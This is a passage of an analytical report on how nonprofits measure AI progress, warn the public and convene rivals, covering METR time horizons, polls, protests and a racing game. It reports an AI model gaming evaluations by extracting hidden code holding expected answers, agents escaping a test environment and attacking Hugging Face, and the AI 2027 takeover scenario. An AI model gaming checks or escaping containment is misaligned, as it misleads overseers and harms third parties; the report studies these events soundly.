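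METR then found a mistake in its own statistics. The software that fitted the curves included an unnecessary penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In the post explaining the correction, METR (2026) also looked for other weak points.

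Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7 when the analyst left out the tasks that METR had made public. The estimate would also have fallen, from 12 hours to 9, if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though it would have performed better. This is because its occasional failures on easy tasks flattened the fitted curve, which raised the estimate. Most reasonable changes to the method lowered the recent 50% figures, but the figures generally stayed within the published error bars.

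In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
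|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR published these values but did not consider any of them a robust measurement. In May, it had already warned on its tracker that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that one of the judgement tasks asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Progress continued, however, on tasks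 with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models can complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

### Whether the graph describes real work

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the companies' internal data to argue that such figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. After adjusting the data for unclear instructions and faulty tools, Naam calculated that the agents reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. His figure for Google was nine minutes. The horizons that people extrapolate from METR's graph were 33 and 41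 times longer, respectively.

Much of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A three-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an expert who knows the code between 10 and 36 minutes. The company data are also biased, because staff choose what to give the agents and may choose harder work as the agents improve.

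That still leaves a gap, and Naam's other claim is more damaging. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. A constant error would only delay the forecast, but slower growth would change it altogether. Four months of data from one company are too little to settle the question. Until there is more such evidence, METR's graph is best read as a trend in tidy tasks with checkable answers.

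### Epoch's index, and tests as targets

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. A statistical model estimates each AI model's capability from the tests it does well on, and each test's difficulty from the AI models that do well on it. The index can therefore compare two AI models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

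Epoch estimates that frontier AI has gained 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. OpenAI tracks its own version of the index and finds a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Naam notes that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every four months, which is close to METR's recent figures. The agreement is reassuring, though both measures depend heavily on tasks that software can grade.

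An index is only as good as its tests, and Epoch has had to correct some of them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch built with OpenAI's money. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. In September it rated SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, as "Flawed", after an OpenAI audit found many cases in which the test rejected correct solutions. Kwa and colleagues had used the same test to check METR's trend.

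Neither measure has a natural unit of capability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts them with temperature, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Nobody knows whether one more point or one more doubling always means the same amount of extra ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) presents evidence that one more doubling does not. Tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. These measures show fairly well which models are better, but claims about exactly how fast AI is improving need more caution.

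Developers can also optimise for a test once it becomes well known. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could train its model on similar tasks and raise its score, perhaps without intending to. A measure meant to warn the public might then guide what companies improve next.

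METR keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public ones. But training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies had deliberately targeted these fields, where software can check the answers. They would have worked on programming even without METR's tests, because customers pay for it. The more serious problem is probably that the public sees rapid progress in the areas that are easiest to measure and assumes that AI is improving as fast everywhere else.

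### AI 2027 and the trouble with dates

Nonprofits also write scenarios, which are detailed stories about a possible future, to show what might follow from the trend on a graph. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. It describes, month by month, how AI systems take over AI research during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the AI systems kill nearly everyone and another in which people slow AI development in time to prevent this.

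A detailed story like this makes an abstract risk much easier to imagine, but the detail also makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. Many readers took it as a prediction, partly because of its title. The authors chose 2027 because it seemed the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The date also depends heavily on small assumptions. METR points out in its note on limits that changing one uncertain number in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

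The best defence of *AI 2027* is that it includes dated figures which anyone can check. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted. If that ratio held, the events of late 2027 would happen around spring 2029. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

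Forecasters may be lenient when they grade their own predictions, but outsiders were checking too. In a discussion thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while a curve from AI 2027 required four hours by the end of the year. He took this as strong evidence against the curve, and Opus 4.5 finished the year at only 27 minutes. But according to Naam's reading of METR's graph, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve required.

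By November 2026 people were drawing opposite conclusions about the original scenario from different evidence. Naam compared the length of tasks in daily work, and thought the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do by more than a hundredfold. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought events were several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) He had in mind a METR study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

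### Asking the experts

Surveys show what a whole profession thinks, which is useful when the public mostly hears from its most confident members. AI Impacts, a research project based in California, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the previous year's survey, the date was 2060.

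The researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked about machines doing every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. Such dates show that many experts take the possibility seriously and are very unsure about the timing, but the dates are poor guides to when anything will happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, asks experts for probabilities on questions that will have a clear answer, so that it can later check who was right. It also recruits superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In its 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent; AI systems reached that standard in July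 2025.

The institute also runs a continuing panel. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The institute deserves credit for publishing this about its own panel. But AI companies improve fastest on benchmarks, so experts who underestimate benchmark scores may be less wrong about jobs or scientific discoveries.

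Specialists' forecasts have also been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher described forecasts for 2026 that seemed much too conservative after one month. The old trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, which METR added to its tracker in February, already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, even after its estimate was corrected in March.

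### Recording what has gone wrong

People who want to know what AI has already done can consult the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems. It is modelled on the records that help airlines learn from accidents. The Partnership on AI launched it in 2020, and another nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, and editors check each one and group it with others about the same event.

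A hospital that is considering an AI tool can use the database to find out whether similar tools have failed elsewhere. The database is much less useful for judging how common such failures are. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023, but AI use and press interest had also grown. Most entries come from news stories, so the database will probably include a deepfake of a film star but miss a person who loses a benefit because of a faulty algorithm. Because it relies on volunteers and journalists, it cannot be as complete as records of serious airline accidents, which airlines have to report.

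### Who uses the results

METR's graph has spread most widely. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises it, but says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople share it endlessly and that Transformer itself regularly cites it. General news has covered it too, for example in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments.

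Press coverage of METR's estimates does not always include their uncertainty. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) clearly explained the disputed figures for that model and put the problem in the headline. Coverage of METR's Anthropic study was more mixed. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported the doubling in its headline and gave the range in the text. Newsroom America mentioned only "a factor of two". Nonprofits that publish such estimates could put the range on the graph itself and in the first sentence of the summary.

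In May 2025 the US Vice President, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the danger became serious enough. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused, China might not.

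## Warning the public and asking it to act

Public warning is speech meant to make people more concerned about a danger or get them to act on it. It often uses the same facts as sense-making, but the speaker has already decided that the audience should worry.

Claims about expert opinion illustrate the difference. In the AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a majority of researchers saw at least a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, depending on the wording of the question. An account of a London protest by the campaign group PauseAI (2026) includes the simpler claim that "most experts" put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any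 human.

The survey gives this claim only weak support. Even with the question wording most favourable to it, barely half of the researchers gave a probability of 10 per cent or more, though the questions were about advanced AI in general rather than superintelligence. A warning has to be simple enough for people to remember, so it will leave out some detail. Exaggerating is riskier than omitting detail, because an opponent who finds one inflated number can use it to dismiss everything else.

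### Signatures, a book, videos and marches

The easiest warning to produce is a short text signed by well-known people. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer agreed. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and chief executives of AI companies signed it.

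Unlike the letter, the sentence made no specific demand, which probably helped it win signatures from the industry, since chief executives could endorse a global priority and keep building the same systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute returned to specific demands with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The title of a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", suggests a milder request for slower development. By that autumn the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly backed pacing the frontier, according to the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

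When respected people sign a public statement, it becomes easier for others to admit that they hold the same view. The number of signatures doesn't show how common the view is, because nobody counts the people who declined to sign.

A book has more room for argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that nobody could control a superintelligent AI built with current methods, and that it would kill everyone. It became a bestseller, and the blogger Zvi credits it with persuading Greg Casar, who chairs the Progressive Caucus in the US Congress, that the danger is real. There is less evidence about its effect on other readers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which Soares co-wrote, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk about the book. The attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group, so the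 results don't show how the argument would affect people who would never go to such a talk.

Campaigners have also turned to online creators, whose audiences are much larger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive that spring which included sponsored posts and a partnership with the YouTuber Hank Green. One eight-week fellowship required creators to devote 60 per cent of their content to AI's effects on society.

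The biggest such campaign, Team Human, began on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Creators published videos and asked their followers to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". CAIS announced that the creators had more than 300 million subscribers combined and that it would deliver the signatures to legislators. The number of signatures will be a better measure of the campaign's effect than the subscriber figure, which counts a person once for every channel they follow and includes many people who will not have watched the videos.

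Paying creators also makes campaigns easy for opponents to attack. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed communication about AI risk as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Campaigns can weaken that charge by naming the funder in the video itself.

Protests are much smaller. In February 2026, PauseAI organised a march in London with Pull the Plug and other groups. About 300 people came, and PauseAI described the march as the largest ever to focus specifically on AI. A month later, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. By contrast, a petition against a proposed data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, but the comparison suggests that more people will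 act against a nearby data centre than against a future superintelligence.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics think extinction warnings do damage by drawing attention away from people AI already harms. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. In reply, *Big bang, low bar* appeals to a basic rule of risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rule is a good reason to discuss extinction, but the discussion could still crowd out other worries.

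Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. In each, one group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential risk. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not style.

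Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
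| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance. The best evidence for distraction, the fall of 0.42 points in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. In June, people still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

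This is good evidence that a person can worry about two kinds of harm at once. But a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose what to fund, and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI systems as human, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics who worry about those institutions can therefore accept all of Hoes and Gilardi's findings.

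The experiments also suggest that a few headlines have little effect. Reading five alarming stories shifted people's answers by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, even when they were asked immediately afterwards.

### Which warnings move people to act

Concern is only useful to a campaign if some of it turns into action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that extinction warnings are bad at prompting action because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statements and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots.

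Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. In October 2025 they and their colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and the least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The researchers combined these choices into a score for each message.

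Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though they did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is "not an effective theme for engaging the public".

That goes further than the method supports. Forced choices rank messages against each other, so a theme can come last even if it would persuade many people who saw it alone. The test also had no control group, didn't measure whether people took action, and used only three messages per theme. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of one odd sentence about an AI therapist, and its average rose to about zero without that sentence.

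People are also poor judges of what will move them. Shreedhar, who led an experiment on climate messages with 350,000 people, told the London School of Economics that people had said they would prefer gentle, polite ones. When her team ran the messages on social media, urgent instructions worked better.

Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest movements, asked donors on Manifund for $52,750 to run experiments on messages about AI. In March 2026 it published a randomised, preregistered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On the lab's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

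Extinction therefore came last in two countries and with two different methods, which makes the result much more credible. The trials disagree about what works best, partly because Seismic did not test environmental harms. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

Two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that the persuasiveness of extinction warnings depends heavily on what has already happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which conservative and liberal Americans turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this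 fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Engagious then replaced the executives with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. In August the new script had what the firm calls "a sizable persuasive effect" on both sides. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The incident may not explain the whole effect, because the firm also made other changes to the script, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The summary gives no sample size or sponsor.

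Some nonprofits publish much weaker evidence about their own work. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, a c4, runs a chatbot that argues that AI threatens humanity. It asks users how helpful the conversation was, from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The average is 4.46, and the fund concludes that users moved nearly halfway towards completely changing their minds. But a user who already agreed with the chatbot and enjoyed the conversation could also answer 5. To measure persuasion, the fund would have to ask users their opinion before and after the conversation, and compare the change with that of people who never used the chatbot.

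### Many people agree, but few put AI first

Polls can measure both agreement (the share of people who accept a view when asked about it) and salience (how high people rank an issue among everything else they care about). Trippenbach and colleagues explain that campaigners need both because officials and organised interests largely decide policy on low-salience issues, whatever the majority would prefer.

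Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of registered US voters called AI very important to their vote in the November 2026 midterm elections. Voters could call as many issues very important as they liked, and AI came 11th of 16. For the economy, the figure was 84 per cent. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that voters told Gallup their priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

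| Poll | Who was behind it | Agreement | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | A nonpartisan research nonprofit | 61% dislike politicians who support data centres near them | 11th of 16 issues |
| David Shor, a Democratic pollster | No client named | 64% think AI could threaten humanity's survival | 22nd of 39 issues |
| Guardrails Action and Data for Progress | An advocacy group for strict AI rules, and a progressive pollster | 60 to 65% in three states think AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival | – |
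| AP-NORC | A news agency and a research institute | – | Well behind the economy and living costs |

Zvi's post relays Shor's figures, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the AP-NORC result. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* covers the Guardrails Action poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio.

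An advocacy group can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publish, so its polls deserve more suspicion than Pew's. Here the sponsor doesn't seem to have distorted the main figure much, since Shor's national result is almost the same. Respondents in both polls were asked whether AI *could* threaten humanity, and even someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can honestly say yes.

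Pew also found that AI was very important to 54 per cent of voters who preferred Democratic candidates and 34 per cent of those who preferred Republicans. Campaigners who want laws that survive a change of government have reason to worry about this partisan gap.

The issue's salience was low but rising in autumn 2026. Shor reported that it had increased as much in one week as in the previous year. Zvi links the rise to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone.

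It is hard to say how much of this change came from campaigns and how much from the summer's incidents, because polls that only track when a rise happened can't separate the two. Three years of statements and letters had produced little lasting public interest, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, and Engagious found that warnings without an incident did not convince conservatives. Both findings suggest that the incidents mattered more. But most of Engagious' participants had still not heard by August of the July attack on Hugging Face, so somebody had to tell them about it and explain why it mattered. Most likely, the people who had been giving warnings publicised the incidents, and the incidents then made their old warnings believable.

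### The case for a mass movement and the case for quiet influence

Until recently, most advocates of AI safety worked out of public view. They took research jobs at AI companies, advised ministers or wrote for think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the "inside game". Transformer credits it with results including President Biden's order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and safety requirements in the EU's AI Act. But President Trump repealed the order, which showed how easily such gains can disappear when few voters are paying attention.

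Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that the AI safety community should stick to quiet influence. He thinks its main assets are its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. To attract a crowd, he argues, the movement would have to take up causes that do not necessarily make good policy, such as a halt to data centres. It might then drop extinction risk, the concern it began with. He also fears that the public would associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

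Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism to work on AI safety, has a similar worry about allies. He expects that passionate people who understand AI poorly would take over a broad coalition, and cites the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

Supporters of a mass movement reply that experts who work quietly will lose to an industry with far more money. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues that Congress will pass AI legislation whether or not the AI safety community takes part, and that organised groups of voters will shape it. He thinks the community can match the industry's power only by joining forces with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance or their children's safety.

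80,000 Hours argues that large majorities already want more careful AI development but don't yet consider it extremely important. It says the US government could stop the race to superintelligence if that became its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue the technology and only a handful of factories make the necessary machines. Voters can help by contacting their representatives. In surveys, more than 90 per cent of congressional staff said that a visit or a personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member.

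The disagreement is about whether people who join over jobs or data centres will support measures that would reduce extreme risks. Engagious found some evidence that they might. Its participants supported six policies, including safety tests, incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. People who campaign against data centres are less reliable allies, because residents who block a project in their own county may be content to see it built in the next one.

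The climate movement held a similar mixture of people together. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the movement's groups used different tactics, from street protest to buying shares in energy companies, but agreed on the goal of limiting global heating. Striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who fear superintelligence share no such goal. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab likewise described protests against AI as local and disconnected.

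Public concern can make private work with lawmakers easier. According to an interview that Zvi quotes, Soares used to struggle to get meetings with members of Congress. After the summer's incidents, he arranged to see one representative in Washington, and about six came, asking how much time was left and what to do.

### What protest does to opinion

There is more research on climate protest than on AI protest. Vandeweerdt and her co-author collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protests over two years. They drew a random sample of 100, weighted towards widely read articles, and showed them to a fairly representative group of adults. In their preliminary results, the articles had mixed but mainly positive effects on environmental attitudes (*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*).

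This method reflects the fact that most people encounter protests through the news, but it is less informative about drivers delayed by one. The result may also not apply to AI campaigns, because the British public had known about climate change for decades before these protests.

A radical group may also make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison, or it could discredit everyone who shares its cause. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 in online experiments with 2,772 people, about the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group with radical tactics. But they were reading short descriptions, whereas Leicht worries about a real scandal in a small field, where outsiders may not know that PauseAI and a think tank are different organisations.

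### When a warning has the wrong effect

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was meant as a warning, but according to Transformer it also partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. MIRI had earlier helped DeepMind find its first investor. Ambitious engineers and investors who hear that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity also hear that it could become extremely powerful, and nonprofits that describe a dangerous capability in detail cannot control who finds it attractive.

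Sceptics add that companies encourage talk of extinction because it makes their products sound impressive. Zvi replies that companies discourage their current staff from talking about it. When Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released interviews with AI company staff about extinction risk, most of the people willing to speak had already left their companies. This is a fair answer to the claim that the warnings are a marketing plan, though sincere warnings could still help to sell AI.

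A warning can also come years before anything visible happens. The Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in March 2023, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. For most of that time, a sceptic could call the warning a false alarm. That would be fair if the warning had said that AI would cause a disaster by 2025, but not if it had said that nobody knows how to control much stronger systems, because that claim gives no date and could be true long before such systems exist.

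Warnings without a date have the opposite problem, since a year without a disaster doesn't count against them. Campaigners could address this by stating in advance what would change their minds, such as developers being able to reliably predict when a new model will disobey. Early warnings may also help people respond to later events. Zvi believes that having read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prepared Casar to react to the attack on Hugging Face.

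In the most serious case, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco between three and four in the morning on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He was reportedly carrying a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction risk from AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over about two years.

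PauseAI responded that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Posting in a group's public forum does not show that a person speaks for the group. Still, this was the second alarm in six months. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist who reportedly belonged to the protest group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence then too.

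Nonprofits have some control over their own language, but they can't control what conclusions readers draw from their warnings. CAIS hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

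Transformer argues that a larger movement would make such attacks less likely by giving angry people something useful to do. It points out that decades of frightening messages about the climate have not led to the violence one might expect. The comparison is reasonable, but people who warn about AI often claim that everyone could die within a few years, a more extreme message than most climate campaigns use. Campaigners who say this can also explain that violence would not help even if they are right, because rival companies would keep racing to build AI after an attack on one executive, whereas a law or treaty could slow them all.

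## Convening: bringing companies, governments and experts into one discussion

A law or treaty that slowed every AI developer would need support from people who seldom meet, such as engineers at rival companies and scientists from hostile states. Convening means bringing them into one discussion on terms the host sets. A nonprofit can do this because the host doesn't need power over the participants.

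A nonprofit that persuades safety staff from rival AI companies to compare dangerous incidents is convening. The staff cannot bind their employers, but they may learn more about what the others would accept. Convening is easy to confuse with negotiation, consultation and standard-setting, which might follow, perhaps years later, if people want companies to report such incidents. Governments negotiate when they bargain over who must report to whom, because each delegation can commit its state. A ministry consults when it asks for comments on a draft rule but keeps the decision for itself. A technical body sets a standard when it follows a formal procedure to define what a report must contain.

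### When talk is enough

Whether a meeting can change anything depends on why the participants are not already cooperating. In one game, two developers each choose to slow down for safety or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to a developer.

| The developer's choice | If the rival slows | If the rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
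| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both slow, but one that slows alone gets nothing. Let p be the probability that one developer assigns to its rival slowing. Slowing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing is better when 4p > p + 2, which means p must exceed two thirds.

A developer that sees a 50 per cent chance that the other will slow down will race, because racing is worth 2.5 and slowing only 2. If a meeting raises its estimate to 80 per cent, slowing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If both developers raise their estimates this way, both will slow down, even without a signed agreement. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

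A promise may not be enough to raise confidence that far. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in some games of this type, even a player who means to race wants the other to slow. Here the racing player would get 3 instead of 2 if the other slowed, so it would make the same promise as an honest player. Guests need evidence that is harder to fake, such as a rival's test results. OpenAI and Anthropic have come close to such an arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*.

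Now suppose that racing against a rival that slows is worth 5, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every value of p. Each developer races even if it is certain that the other will slow, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which enforcement can solve but greater confidence in the rival cannot. A fine worth more than 1 for racing would turn the dilemma back into a stag hunt, and one worth more than 2 would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did.

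Nobody knows which game AI companies are playing. The two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where both firms may race forever, is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. But the payoffs depend partly on what developers believe. If a company learns at a meeting that winning the race could also destroy it, its payoff for winning might fall from 5 to 3. However, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for hosts, recall several occasions when people who heard about extreme risks became keener for their own group to build powerful AI.

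### What the host decides

The guide draws on earlier scientific conferences and handbooks of unofficial diplomacy. It acknowledges that it was written with little experience of AI safety dialogues, so its advice is informed opinion rather than a tested method.

The host first decides whom to invite. Guest and colleagues recommend people who are well connected to the groups the host wants to influence, will follow the rules and can look beyond official positions. A meeting of only Americans and Chinese may reach agreement more easily, but including other countries makes it look less like a contest between two powers. Since most other countries with leading AI researchers are American allies, inviting them can also make the meeting seem biased against China.

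Guests will also ask who is paying. The Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics thought too friendly to communism. The location matters for similar reasons. Singapore and Switzerland are popular because both have fairly good relations with Washington and Beijing.

Next, the host decides what guests may repeat. Many hosts use the Chatham House Rule, under which guests may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This lets people speak more freely, and it keeps a sensible proposal from becoming controversial because of who made it. But it also makes holding people to what they said harder. Paul Berg, the main organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, invited journalists. He thought their presence kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting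 whose conclusions everyone else had to accept.

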